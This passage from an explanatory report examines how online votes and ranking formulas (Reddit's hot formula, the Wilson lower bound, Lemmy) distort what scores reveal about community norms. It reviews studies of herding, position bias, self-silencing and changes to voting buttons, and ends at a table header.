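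In another example, two answers get three upvotes each, but one is always ranked first and the other always second. The second-ranked answer gets a slightly higher score (0.486 against 0.466) because upvotes are harder to win in that position. If both get three downvotes instead, the second-ranked answer gets a slightly lower score (−0.486 against −0.467).

The result for downvotes would not carry over to most real forums. Each example has its own estimate of β, which is negative when every vote is a downvote, but a real community has one β for all its votes. In the politics community on Stack Exchange, upvotes become less likely further down the page, so β is positive. A downvote at the top is therefore more unexpected than one lower down, and counts for more.

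The model also treats every vote against the majority as a judgment of the answer, but some voters are trying to correct the score. Examples include Slashdot's "Overrated" marks and the upvotes that corrected a downvote in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that people reviewing products vote this way too. Where such voting is common, giving extra weight to dissenting votes will overcorrect.

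### How well the corrections work

Liu and colleagues tested their method on the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities. Nobody knows the true quality of the answers, so they used two substitutes: how positive the comments under an answer were, and how helpful GPT-4o judged the answer to be. They ranked the answers by raw score, by the Chinese Voting Process and by their own method, and compared each ranking with both substitutes. The ranking from their own method came closest in about three quarters of the communities (89 to 94, depending on the substitute and the measure of closeness).

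A method can win often but only by a small margin, so the table shows the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) for three of the communities, averaged over questions. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Community | Compared with | Raw score | Chinese Voting Process | Counterfactual Voting Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| politics | Comments | 0.025 | 0.147 | 0.175 |
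| politics | GPT-4o | 0.082 | 0.214 | 0.257 |
| mathoverflow | Comments | 0.103 | 0.058 | 0.116 |
| mathoverflow | GPT-4o | 0.106 | 0.028 | 0.150 |
| codegolf.meta | Comments | 0.166 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| codegolf.meta | GPT-4o | 0.180 | 0.151 | 0.157 |

If there are no ties, a tau of *t* means that the rankings agree on a share (1 + *t*)/2 of all pairs, which puts these results on the same scale as an audit. In the politics community, the correction raised agreement with the comments from 51% of pairs to 59%. Its highest tau in the eight communities reported in detail was 0.257, which means agreement on about 63% of pairs. The paper says the new method had the highest correlation with comments in all eight communities, but in its own figures for codegolf.meta, where members discuss how to run a programming puzzle site, the raw score did better than either correction.

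Low correlations could mean that the corrected ranking is poor or that the substitute measures of quality are. Comments are a doubtful guide to quality. In the researchers' example, someone asks for a book on a branch of mathematics, and the comments under one answer are friendly but mostly recommend other people's lecture notes, so they reveal little about the answer. Commenters can also see an answer's score and rank, so the biases that affect votes may affect comments too.

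GPT-4o's ratings are not a separate check. The researchers gave the model each answer with its comments and asked it, in the same prompt, to score how positive the comments were and to rate the answer "considering all the COMMENTS". If the comments were misleading, the comment scores and the answer ratings would probably be wrong in the same direction. A blind audit by members would be a much better test, and 334 pairs from one community would be enough to start with.

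The researchers also simulated votes from their own model, so they knew each answer's true quality. For the politics community, tau was 0.488 for their method and 0.378 for the raw score, meaning that the two ordered about 74% and 69% of pairs correctly. So even when the model describes voters perfectly, its ranking gets about a quarter of pairs wrong, because most answers have few votes. The real politics data had about 17 votes per answer and included only questions with at least five answers besides any accepted one. The ranking would presumably be less accurate for questions with less activity.

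Real voters also respond to things the model leaves out. It assumes that only an answer's length affects both its earlier votes or rank and the next vote, but its author's reputation could too. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) studied this in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, using Stack Exchange, where each answer appears with its author's reputation score and badges. An author with a high reputation may attract upvotes both early and late, and a model that ignores reputation will wrongly attribute some of them to herding or quality.

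They looked for instruments, which are variables that affect the final vote only by changing one influence, such as the early votes. Compared with this method, ordinary regression underestimated the effect of gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 and overestimated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. The method has a weakness, since the data can't prove that an instrument doesn't affect the final vote in some other way. But the differences are large enough that anyone using a vote-history correction should add the author's reputation to it, which Liu and colleagues say their model allows.

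The method's most serious gap is that it uses only the votes people cast, so it leaves out those who read an answer without voting or never scrolled down to it. The rank term adjusts for whether votes lower down are more or less favourable, but it can't supply the votes an answer would have had at the top. In an experiment modelled on Stack Exchange, *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that even a small change of position could make people up to 30% more likely to choose an answer than if the order were random. A site that logs page views could correct for this, but anyone without those logs has to show people the neglected answers and ask whether they approve of them.

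### A fair count of one group's taste

Neither an audit nor a correction removes majority bias. In the forum with 600 members in group A and 400 in group B, everyone already votes independently, so there should be no herding for a vote-history correction to remove. If an auditor pairs comments that only A likes with comments that only B likes, the A comment wins each pair by about 60 to 40. The A comment also has the higher score each time, so the auditor concludes that the score is right in 100% of pairs.

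Separate results for each group would show the disagreement, because in every pair members of A would choose the higher-scoring comment and members of B would choose the other one.

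## What votes do to what people post

An audit can only compare comments that people posted. If members of group B stop posting because they keep being outvoted, their opinions disappear from the scores and from any audit of them.

In the 600/400 forum, 40 of every 100 comments come from B at first. Suppose half of B's posters stop posting after a few weeks of scores around −200. B now writes 20 comments for every 60 from A, or a quarter of the total. New members who judge the forum by what they read will think B is much smaller than it is, and those who agree with B may decide not to post either. If that halves B's posting again, its share falls to one comment in seven, although B still makes up 40% of the membership.

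Members of A may also start repeating whatever did well. Everyone then votes on a narrower set of comments, and a researcher who reads the top ones will find more agreement than before. If 200 members of B leave altogether, the score of the comment that only A likes rises from +200 to +400 without anyone changing their mind.

In the 1970s, the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this kind of loop the spiral of silence. In her theory, people who think they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes their side look even smaller. How far this happens on a forum depends on how many people keep quiet and whether votes are the reason.

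### Opinions that members keep to themselves

Existing posts can't show which opinions people hold back, so Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, asked Reddit users directly. They needed divisive topics that community members considered fair to discuss. Because existing posts might leave out topics people avoid, they gave GPT-4 the names, descriptions and rules of r/politics and r/worldnews and had it propose 20 topics for each community, with opposing opinions on each topic.

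The researchers dropped seven of the 40 topics because the opinions were incomplete, confusing or not really opposed. Active members of the two subreddits checked the rest, and the researchers then dropped three more. They picked 11 of the remaining 30 at random, including abortion, military spending and affirmative action. Finally, other members saw each topic beside four from real, contentious posts and chose the one least likely to appear in their subreddit. They chose the generated topic 18.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

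People recruited through a paid survey site then answered questions about political subreddits they used, after passing a quiz on what gets posted there. For each topic, they said which opinion they held, how much they thought most members agreed with it, and whether the subreddit should allow it. They then imagined a thread in which nobody had yet expressed that opinion, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to post it and how likely to upvote it if someone else did. The researchers excluded opinions that participants thought the subreddit shouldn't allow, unreliable answers, and people or subreddits with too few responses. That left 439 responses from 58 people, covering twelve subreddits.

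When people thought their opinion was in the minority, they were not likely to post it in 72.1% of cases. But many people rarely post anything, and about half of the opinions that participants thought were popular would also have gone unposted. The paper gives the share of popular opinions that people would post as 47.2% in one passage and 52.8% in another, compared with 27.9% for minority opinions. Being in the minority therefore accounts for only roughly 19 to 25 percentage points of the 72.1%.

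The gap also varied by topic. On affirmative action, people were about four times as likely to post an opinion they thought was popular as one they thought was unpopular. On drone warfare, they were more willing to post opinions they thought were unpopular.

Only about a quarter of the responses (some 110) concerned minority opinions, and these included cases where the participant thought most members were neutral. Participants were also predicting how they would behave in an imaginary thread. A single survey can show that people keep quiet, but not whether more of them do so over time. Participants weren't asked whether downvotes discouraged them from speaking up.

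People were more willing to upvote than to post, probably because upvotes are anonymous. They were likely to upvote 83.0% of the opinions they thought were popular and 65.4% of those they thought were not. After Zhao and colleagues allowed for other differences, such as how strongly people agreed with the opinion, the remaining gap could have been due to chance (p = 0.07).

If the gap is real, it makes majority bias worse. In the 600/400 forum, 83% of A gives 498 upvotes and 65.4% of B gives about 262, so A's advantage grows from 1.5:1 to 1.9:1. But participants would upvote just over half of the minority opinions they wouldn't post themselves, so votes can reflect some opinions that their holders never post, as long as someone else does.

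The gap in willingness to post was 0.29 points smaller on the seven-point scale for each standard deviation increase in how diverse participants rated a community, and 0.31 points larger for each standard deviation increase in the share of posts that moderators removed. Neither result is secure, because both lost statistical significance when the researchers treated the ratings as ordered categories instead of numbers.

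The evidence on moderation is also inconsistent. By another measure, people were less willing to post minority opinions in subreddits with more subscribers per moderator, where moderation would normally be lighter. Some participants preferred to post an opinion where it was in the minority, but only in r/changemyview and r/conspiracy. Those two subreddits had the highest and lowest removal rates of the twelve, at 41.5% and 16.0%, so a community's purpose may matter more than how much its moderators remove.

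A separate comparison covered r/politics, where every post must link to an article from an approved outlet. Of 218 active members surveyed, 58.6% were liberal. Among nearly 30,000 links from 2022 and 2023 to outlets with a known political leaning, 74.4% went to liberal-leaning ones. Judging members by these links would overestimate the liberal share by about 16 points. Self-silencing could explain the gap, but so could a few very active liberal posters or the choice of approved outlets.

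### Dissenters who speak up

People who disagree with a group sometimes talk more. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) set up six private subreddits and invited 520 people in the United States to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. They surveyed participants throughout, so they could compare people who commented with people who only read.

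In all, 331 people wrote 5,819 comments. Those who followed the discussions without commenting were more likely to find them toxic and the group disrespectful. But among people who commented, those who saw more toxicity wrote more. So did those who thought the group's opinions were far from their own, the opposite of what the spiral of silence would predict.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the survey by Zhao and colleagues, who asked whether people would raise an unpopular opinion at all. The experiment measured how much people wrote once they had joined in. A thread can contain plenty of dissent even if most dissenters stay out of it, because one dissenter who answers six critics writes six comments. The experiment's participants were mostly liberal and agreed on many issues, so it is weaker evidence about groups with a large, organised minority.

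The researchers tried two ways of getting more people to contribute. In two of the subreddits, they paid participants $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment, which made participation moderately more even. In two others, they reminded people to be civil, which had no detectable effect on participation or toxicity. There was little toxicity to reduce, and the moderators didn't enforce the reminder by removing comments.

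The Max Planck Society's *Online discussions*, a summary of the experiment, recommends rewarding people's first contributions and limiting how many comments one person can write. A limit would give quieter members more room, but it would also restrict a dissenter answering six critics.

Participants whose earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes also tended to comment more the next day. Oswald and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. They did not assign the votes at random, so keen participants may have written better comments and would have kept writing without the upvotes.

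### What authors do after a vote

Authors whose comments attract downvotes might improve, give up or persist. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, looked for these reactions in 42 million comments on four news sites, including CNN and Breitbart. They trained a program to predict from a comment's wording what share of its votes would be upvotes, and used the prediction as a measure of quality. They then paired authors who had similar histories and had written comments of equal predicted quality, but where readers had received one comment well and the other badly, and compared the next three comments by each author.

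The quality of authors' posts fell after a bad reception and showed no consistent change after a good one. Authors posted about 30% more often after a bad reception, about 20% more often after a good one, and about 15% less often after getting no feedback. They were also more likely to downvote others in the week after a bad reception. The researchers suggest that communities might do better to ignore bad comments than to downvote them.

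Readers also became harsher towards downvoted authors. On CNN, these authors' next comments in the same thread received a share of upvotes 48 percentage points lower than predicted from their wording. Some downvotes on a comment may therefore be a reaction to its author or to an earlier quarrel, which makes scores a less reliable measure of what the community thinks of the comment itself.

The finding on quality is less certain than the one on how often people post. The program's predictions correlated at only 0.22 with the actual shares of upvotes, so comments it rated as equal may have differed in ways that readers noticed. It had also learned to judge quality from votes. If an author reacts to downvotes by defending an unpopular opinion at greater length, the program could rate that as worse writing. People also rated 171 comments without knowing who had written them, and it is somewhat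 reassuring that their ratings matched the program's predictions better than they matched the votes.

*Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* finds that upvotes have a small but mostly welcome effect on people's behaviour. The study separated high-scoring posts from low-scoring ones in the same way as *The Language of Approval*, and matched people who wrote high-scoring posts with similar people who wrote low-scoring ones. It then compared how each group's behaviour changed between the two weeks before the post and the two weeks after it.

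The successful authors' later posts scored an estimated 57% higher than they otherwise would have. These authors also posted 2.24% more per day, and moderators removed 2.58% fewer of their posts per day. Both changes were larger for newcomers. All of these effects are small compared with the ordinary differences between authors. Even the 57% increase is only 0.14 standard deviations, because scores vary so much.

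The increase in scores may not mean that the writers had learned what the community wanted, since someone who had just found a popular subject would show the same pattern. The researchers also suspect a snowball effect, in which each success encourages the writer again.

Authors' later posts became slightly less similar to their successful one, by 0.34%. If authors were repeating what had worked, their posts should have become more similar to it. There is little sign here that upvotes narrow what each author writes, at least within two weeks.

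A forum can still become narrower if some people post more and others stop. In Cheng and colleagues' data, though, people whose posts received no votes were more likely to stop than people who were downvoted. Zhu, Khern-am-nuai and Yu, in *Negative Peer Feedback and User Content Generation*, similarly found that members of a restaurant-review site were more likely to stay after negative feedback than after none. Position bias leaves some posts without votes, so it may drive away more people than downvotes do.

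AI agents may respond to votes as well, though the evidence is mixed. Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a network where agents post and vote while people watch. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agents with the most karma wrote about 60% of their posts there after their highest-scoring one. Of 9,214 agents with a written character description, 71% posted things less similar to that description after their highest-scoring post. But the study had no comparison group, and agents drifted from their descriptions over time anyway. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents' next posts moved closer to their high-scoring ones and away from their low-scoring ones. Shuffling the scores at random gave the same result, so the agents did not seem to be learning from votes. Votes on Moltbook are also scarce and depend on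 the agents' instructions. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 97.3% of comments had no upvotes, and that upvotes on comments rose after the site's instructions told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed.

### Finding good posts before their authors leave

If authors tend to leave when nobody responds, moderators could help by noticing good posts that voters have missed. Reddit gives moderators a queue of reported and removed content, which directs their attention to problems. Lambert, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, built a browser extension that adds a "Positive Queue" for content worth encouraging. The extension predicts how well the community will receive a post, shows information about the author's history, and lets moderators reward the author and explain what they liked.

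The researchers tried it with five moderators, four of whom had between 6 and 14 years of experience. The moderators combined the predictions with actual votes and their own judgment. If a post had a good prediction but few votes, people might have overlooked it. The moderators also used some of the new features for purposes the researchers had not designed them for, such as finding people to punish or reviewing past decisions.

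Lambert and colleagues did not test whether the queue changes what members post. The queue could help good posts that had bad luck, but its predictions would reproduce any majority bias. In the 600/400 forum, it would bring back neglected comments from A and leave B's where they were, unless a moderator decided otherwise.

### Milder comments or missing ones

Some evidence suggests that downvotes improve discussion by calming people down. The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* describes an early version of a study by Varad Deolankar, Jessica Fong and S. Sriram, who tracked Reddit users' comments, scores and karma every day. The researchers used Google's language software to measure the emotional intensity of each comment. They compared comments whose scores had fallen from positive to negative with comments by the same user whose scores had fallen without changing sign.

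After an intense comment received a negative score, its author tended to write less intensely if they returned to the topic. Upvotes had no equivalent effect. The researchers suggest that people may be protecting their reputation or learning what others will accept.

The study has since appeared in the Journal of Marketing Research. *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that downvoted users posted more, softened their tone and did not retreat into isolated communities. The increase in posting is relative to people who received no feedback, according to the published abstract, reprinted in National Affairs' *Selling advice*. This supports what Cheng and colleagues found about how often people post, but not their finding that the comments get worse. Calmer comments aren't always better, and the two studies covered different sites and measured different things.

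The software measured strength of feeling, not how extreme an opinion was, although the University of Michigan presents the result as a way to moderate extreme views. People can defend an extreme position calmly or a moderate one furiously. The researchers say it is an open question whether the effect would extend to emotionally charged subjects such as politics and religion, where the spiral of silence is most likely.

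The condition "if they wrote about it again" matters most because downvotes could calm some people and silence others. Suppose ten members post angry comments defending an unpopular opinion, and all ten comments get negative scores. Six of them return to the subject with calmer comments. The other four never mention it again but post more about other subjects. Someone who compares comments on the subject before and after will find that the tone has softened, and someone who counts all comments may find that activity has risen. Both would be right, even though four of the ten members had stopped defending the opinion.

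Dissenters receive lower scores in some political subreddits, so votes could realistically discourage them from posting. If people with minority opinions get more downvotes than others for equally heated comments, they have more reason to drop the subject. To find out whether they do drop it, researchers would have to follow every author, including those who never return to the topic, and ask them privately what they think. They would also need to compare majority and minority comments of similar intensity.

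| What to measure | If downvotes only calm people down | If downvotes also silence the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who return to the topic | About as many as without downvotes, on both sides | Fewer, mainly on the minority side |
| Tone of those who return | Milder on both sides | Possibly milder too |
| Opinions in later comments | Same balance as before | Fewer minority opinions |
| Opinions in a private survey | Same balance as before | Same balance as before |

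A change in tone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart, since tone may soften in both cases. The clearest sign of silencing would be minority opinions becoming rarer in the comments but staying as common in the private survey. If they become rarer in both, people may have changed their minds, or those who held them may have left. The survey needs to include former members to tell these apart.

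Even then, downvotes might not be the cause, because a heated comment also attracts angry replies. A site could test this by hiding downvotes from a random half of authors while keeping everything else the same, including comment order. If authors who can see their downvotes drop the topic more often than those who can't, the downvotes are at least part of the cause.

Such a test would still miss people who never post because they have seen what happens to others. To include them, the site could hide negative scores on everyone's comments from a random group of readers. It could then compare how many readers in each group post an opinion they had privately said was in the minority.

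## Choosing what voters see and how items are ranked

A site can change the voting itself instead of correcting the totals afterwards. It can hide negative scores, change the order of items, guarantee that new items are seen, or ask voters a different question. Most of these changes fix only one fault.

### Reddit's "hot" formula

For years, Reddit ordered its posts with a formula that anyone could look up. Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, reproduces it. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, it is

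hot = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + seconds/45,000.

The seconds run from a fixed moment in December 2005 to the post's submission. Newer posts therefore start with a larger bonus, and a post's value never falls with age.

Because of the logarithm, a score of 10 adds 1 to the value, a score of 100 adds 2, and a score of 1,000 adds 3, so the first 10 votes count as much as the next 90. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times the score to rank equally with one submitted 12.5 hours later.

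This gives early votes much more weight than later ones. Going from a score of 1 to 2 helps a post's ranking as much as being posted 3 hours and 46 minutes later, while going from 100 to 101 helps as much as being posted about 3 minutes later. The second point therefore counts roughly 70 times as much as the 101st, even before the better position attracts any further votes.

Miller shows that the formula is close to the best possible one under some simple assumptions. Visitors return at random times, gain something from a new post they like, lose as much from a new post they dislike, and get nothing from a post they have already seen. The best order then comes from

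ln(*U* − *D*) − ln(*U* + *D* + 2) − *t*/*S*,

where *U* and *D* are the upvotes and downvotes, *t* is the post's age and *S* is the average time between visits. Reddit's formula matches this for people who visit every 5.43 hours, except that it lacks the middle term, which divides the score by the number of votes. Without that term, a post with 600 upvotes and 400 downvotes ranks above one of the same age with 150 upvotes and no downvotes. With it, the second post wins easily. Miller doesn't recommend simply adding the term, because the model treats all liked posts as equally enjoyable and would push exceptional ones off the page too soon.

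Reddit now keeps its formulas secret, so researchers have to infer them from the results. For *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2026), Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded the top 100 posts on r/popular, a site-wide feed of trending posts, every two minutes for almost 11 months in 2022 and 2023. In a sample of 10,000 posts, those with twice as many votes in the previous ten minutes had 161% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later. Twice as many comments went with 92% higher odds. The share of votes that were upvotes made no clear difference, though it was above 90% for most posts, so it had little room to vary.

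The r/popular feed seems to rank posts more by activity than by approval. Moving up the feed also increases a post's activity. Posts that rose at least one place then received about 8% more comments than similar posts that didn't, and those that rose five or more places received about 10% more. A study of norms based on the top posts in r/popular would therefore partly measure what people argued about.

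### Ranking by the worst plausible share of upvotes

Raw scores also mislead when items have different numbers of votes. *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (Miller, 2009) compares an item with 600 positive and 400 negative ratings to one with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative. The second has the higher score, +1,000 against +200, although a smaller share of its ratings are positive (55% against 60%). Ranking by percentage can instead favor items with few votes, so an item with two upvotes and no downvotes ranks above one with 100 upvotes and one downvote.

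Miller recommends the Wilson lower bound, named after Edwin Wilson, who worked out the mathematics in 1927. It treats the votes as a sample, calculates a range that probably contains the true share of upvotes, and ranks items by the bottom of that range. If *p* is the observed share and *n* the number of votes, the bound is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√((*p*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/4*n*)/*n*)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

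with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval.

| Upvotes out of all votes | Share | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.21 |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.60 |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 0.71 |

A comment with 80 upvotes out of 100 votes ranks above one with 9 out of 10 because 10 votes are too few to show that 90% of all voters would like the second comment.

Reddit adopted this method for comments in 2009 and called it "best". Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes an explanation by Randall Munroe, who draws the webcomic xkcd. In his example, a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote (a lower bound of 0.62 at 95% confidence) may rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes (0.54). LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, copied the method. *New best comment sorting system* explains that under the old ranking by score, a good comment that arrived late could get stuck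 near the bottom.

The method corrects for small samples but does little for late comments. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) argues that the earliest comments still tended to stay on top. A comment with no votes has a bound of 0, however good it is, and needs ten upvotes in a row to pass a comment with 80 upvotes out of 100 votes. It may never get them if few people scroll far enough to see it.

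The calculation also assumes that people vote independently. In the cascade example, the post with 101 upvotes and no downvotes has a Wilson bound of 0.96. The post with 61 independent upvotes and 40 downvotes has a bound of 0.51, although its votes were much better evidence that it fitted the forum's norms.

Ranking by the lower bound also leaves majority bias in place. In the 600/400 forum, the comment that only group A likes has a bound of 0.57, so it still ranks above the comment that 55% of each group likes, which has a bound of 0.52.

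Lemmy, open-source software for running communities like Reddit's, uses a formula that takes age into account. Lemmy's rank is proportional to

log(3 + score) / (hours + 2)^1.8,

with a minimum of zero for very low scores. Under this formula, a one-hour-old comment with no votes ranks above a six-hour-old comment with a score of 100. Late comments certainly get their turn, but the order on the page then says little about what members approve of, so an analyst has to go back to the votes.

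Another approach is to count the people who saw an item and didn't vote. Miller suggests ranking by upvotes per page view, since many people who find something mediocre won't bother to rate it. For sites without such data, *Ranking News Items With Upvotes* estimates the audience from an item's age. If people visit at random every 5.43 hours on average, about 17% will have visited within an hour and 89% within 12 hours, so 10 upvotes after one hour are equivalent to 53 after twelve. This assumes that every visitor sees every item, so it underrates items that have been on later pages, where fewer visitors see them.

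### Giving new items an audience

No formula can determine whether people would like a comment that nobody has seen, so the site has to place it where some readers will see it before it has the votes to justify that position.

The simplest method is to shuffle the items for each reader, which removes position bias. Shuffling doesn't remove herding if the scores are visible, as the random-grid version of the music experiment showed. It also makes long discussions hard to read. In *Comment vote counts are now visible again*, a member of Tildes, a small discussion site, argued that sorting by votes was the big improvement over older forums, where a popular topic could run to a hundred pages of posts in chronological order.

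Another member of Tildes proposed counting votes up to a low ceiling, such as 10, and shuffling only the comments that reached it. In a thread where the top comments had 43, 22, 14 and 11 votes, each of the four would sometimes come first. Critics replied that nearly every comment would reach the ceiling once the site grew. Some suggested a ceiling that rises with the activity in the thread.

A ceiling would also reduce majority bias on a site like Tildes, which counts only positive votes. In the 600/400 forum, a comment that only A likes gets 600 votes and one that only B likes gets 400. Both exceed the ceiling, so B's comments would take about 40% of the top places instead of none. But a comment that most of both groups like would get no advantage over one that only A or only B likes, and ten friends could raise any comment to the same level.

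A site can also keep its normal ranking and reserve a few places for new items. *Randomize HN* (2013) proposed putting random new submissions on the front page of Hacker News, which a post could often reach with two or three early votes. If 3 of 30 places went to new submissions for ten minutes each, the site could show 432 of them a day. When Stoddard collected his data, members submitted roughly 360 articles a day, so each could have had a turn.

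The drawback is that readers see weaker posts. If one new submission in 20 is worth reading, nearly all of the reserved places will hold poor posts at any given moment, and a tenth of the front page is a lot to give up to them. According to a note added to *Randomize HN* in 2019, growth had weakened the proposal because many more low-quality submissions were competing for the same random places. With ten times as many submissions, only about one in eight would get a place.

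A turn must also be long enough to be informative. If 200 people see a post that 5% of readers would upvote, it will usually get 4 to 16 votes. A post that 10% would upvote will usually get 12 to 28. Because these ranges overlap, 200 views are too few to rank ordinary posts, though they are enough to identify one that is far better than the rest. The votes are still valuable for research because each post held the same position for the same time, so an analyst can compare posts without estimating the effect of position.

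### Hiding the scores

Hiding the vote total prevents voters from copying it. If the forum in the cascade example hid the first 21 votes, a majority of those voters would be right about 83% of the time, compared with 63% for a crowd that sees every earlier vote.

It is less clear how long a real site should hide scores. Judging by the Reddit experiment with random votes, an hour may be enough for comments but too short for posts. Waiting for a set number of votes makes more sense than waiting for a set time, because one post can collect hundreds of votes in an hour while another gets none.

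Hiding scores doesn't help much if the site still ranks comments by them. Readers know that the comment at the top is popular, and some will let that influence their votes. To keep votes independent, the site has to shuffle the comments for as long as it hides the scores.

Tildes hid the vote counts on comments for about a week and then asked members what they thought. Several preferred having the counts hidden. One said the counts had influenced their opinion of comments, and that a popular comment they disagreed with no longer made them want to write an angry reply. Another felt their own comments had become more natural. But one member found the site lonelier because there was no sign that anybody had read what they wrote, and another had relied on votes to judge whether their comments were any good. Some suggested a compromise of showing the counts only to each comment's author.

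These are the opinions of people who cared enough to comment, and Tildes did not report whether votes or comments changed. The compromise would meet the main complaint while still preventing voters from copying each other. But authors would still feel any downvotes, so it wouldn't help people whom low scores discourage from posting.

*Upvotes?* (Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff, 2023) describes a field experiment by Matias and colleagues in which hiding downvotes alone raised the share of commenters who had not spoken up in political subreddits before. This would be expected if fear of downvotes had kept some people quiet.

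### Asking voters a different question

A site can also let readers show disagreement with a separate vote. On LessWrong, readers can vote on a comment's overall quality and on whether they agree with it. The agreement vote doesn't affect the order of comments or the author's karma.

In the 600/400 forum, suppose someone from B writes a careful argument. Everyone in B likes it. Everyone in A thinks it is wrong, but half of them think it is well made. With separate votes, its quality score could be +400 (700 to 300) and its agreement score −200. With only one kind of vote, it might have scored −200 and sunk in the ranking. Comments with high quality and low agreement scores are useful to researchers because they show which kinds of dissent a community welcomes.

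This works only if people in A are willing to reward an argument they reject. Reddit and Slashdot have long asked their members to do so, with limited success. A separate vote on agreement may help because people can register disagreement without misusing the first vote, but some will vote the same way on both. A site can check for this by measuring how often the two votes differ, since a second vote that almost always matches the first adds little information.

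Votes can also carry labels. Slashdot made its moderators attach a word to each point, and a member of Tildes proposed making positive labels the only way to vote. Readers would choose from a list such as "interesting", "well-written" or "thought-provoking", and could then sort a discussion by any of them. There would be no single top comment, and the funniest comment wouldn't have to compete with the most informative one. Another member liked the idea but warned that the extra complexity could have unforeseen effects. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite research by Stroud and colleagues, who found that people used even a single button differently depending on whether it said "recommend", "like" or "respect".

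### Removing votes altogether

Some communities remove downvotes to stop people abusing them. LessWrong once switched them off for everyone, including honest members. Members commenting on *Downvotes temporarily disabled* discussed how to deal with sock puppets, extra accounts that one person uses to pose as several.

According to Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues found that a popular forum had more posts and replies after it removed downvoting, and that the replies were less toxic and more varied.

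Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues studied what happened when political subreddits changed which voting buttons they displayed. They collected 155 million comments from 55 subreddits between 2010 and 2018. Nine of these subreddits had changed their buttons. Seven removed the downvote, and six of those later removed the upvote too. The other two removed both at once.

Two people labelled 4,500 comments, which the researchers used to train a language model to recognise 13 features, such as emotional language or an argument based on facts. They combined the features into three styles. Deliberative comments give facts and structured reasons. Civic comments appeal to a shared identity and call for specific action. Demagogic comments rely on emotion, unsupported claims and "us against them" rhetoric. The researchers then compared the changes in each of the nine subreddits with changes over the same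 period in a similar subreddit that had kept both buttons.

Discussion was most demagogic on subreddits with no voting at all. After subreddits removed only the downvote, discussion became less demagogic and more deliberative and civic, but this reversed when they removed the upvote too. On r/Conservative, for example, 13% of arguments were demagogic with upvotes only and 16% with no votes. The two subreddits that removed both buttons at once, r/vegan and r/unpopularopinion, also became more demagogic.

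These results do not establish that removing votes turns people into demagogues. Despite the millions of comments, only nine communities made a change, and only two went straight from both buttons to none. Moderators also chose when to make the change. r/exmuslim removed downvotes because people were abusing them, and others wanted a "safe space". If moderators act when a discussion is unusually bad, it will probably improve afterwards whatever they do, but if they act when many hostile visitors are arriving, it may get worse for reasons unrelated to the buttons.

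The researchers argue that moderators were reacting to misuse of the buttons, not to how people argued, but visitors who come to downvote often come to quarrel too. They controlled for the year, a comment's depth in its thread and six kinds of moderation rule, but still call their results mainly observational. Some of the raw figures also conflict. The paper gives the share of unsupported arguments on r/politics with both buttons as 11% in one passage and 5.8% in another.

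A comparison like this can show that voting and tone changed together in several communities, and that similar communities without the voting change did not follow the same course. To show that the buttons caused the change in tone, moderators would have to remove them in randomly chosen weeks or threads. Even that experiment would measure only how people argue, and a forum could become more polite without its scores becoming a better guide to its norms.

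### Changes since 2025

Stack Overflow is one of several sites that have recently changed who can vote or what votes do. It used to require 15 points of reputation to upvote and 125 to downvote, but now gives newcomers "free votes" before they reach those levels. It says this teaches them how voting works and is one of the best ways to bring them back, though it published no figures with the announcement (Stack Overflow, 2025). The change should make scores depend less on established members, but new voters may not yet know what the site considers a good answer.

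Reddit announced in December 2025 that it would stop using r/popular as a default feed. According to The Express Tribune's *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds* (2025), chief executive Steve Huffman said the feed mainly showed what the most active users liked and didn't reflect the wider community. Personalised feeds should reduce that problem for readers but make upvotes harder for researchers to interpret. If Reddit shows a post mostly to people it expects to like it, a high share of upvotes may reflect Reddit's choice of audience more than the community's views.

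Also in 2025, Reddit began warning members who repeatedly upvote content that breaks its policies. *Reddit Will Now Warn Users Who Upvote Content That Violates Its Policies* quotes the company as saying that such votes interfere with a system that relies on members to downvote and report bad content. Members may now hesitate to upvote anything that might break the policies, so a drop in upvotes for abusive comments after the change wouldn't by itself show that members have become less tolerant of abuse.

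Bluesky, a social network of short posts, announced a test of private "dislikes" in its *Progress Update*. A dislike mainly affects what the person who casts it sees and, to a lesser extent, what others in the same "social neighborhood" see. The aim is to make feeds more personal and low-quality replies less visible. According to heise online's *Short message service*, people apparently won't learn that someone disliked their post, which should ease the fear of bullying that a similar test on Twitter had raised.

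When dislikes are private, people can't see the total and follow the crowd, and a majority can't push a reply down for the whole site. But outside researchers can't see the dislikes either, so they can measure only approval. Bluesky also plans to favour replies from people close to the reader's social neighbourhood, so readers may see less disagreement than there is.

The table matches each fault to the design change that addresses it most directly.

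| Fault | Design change | What can still go wrong |
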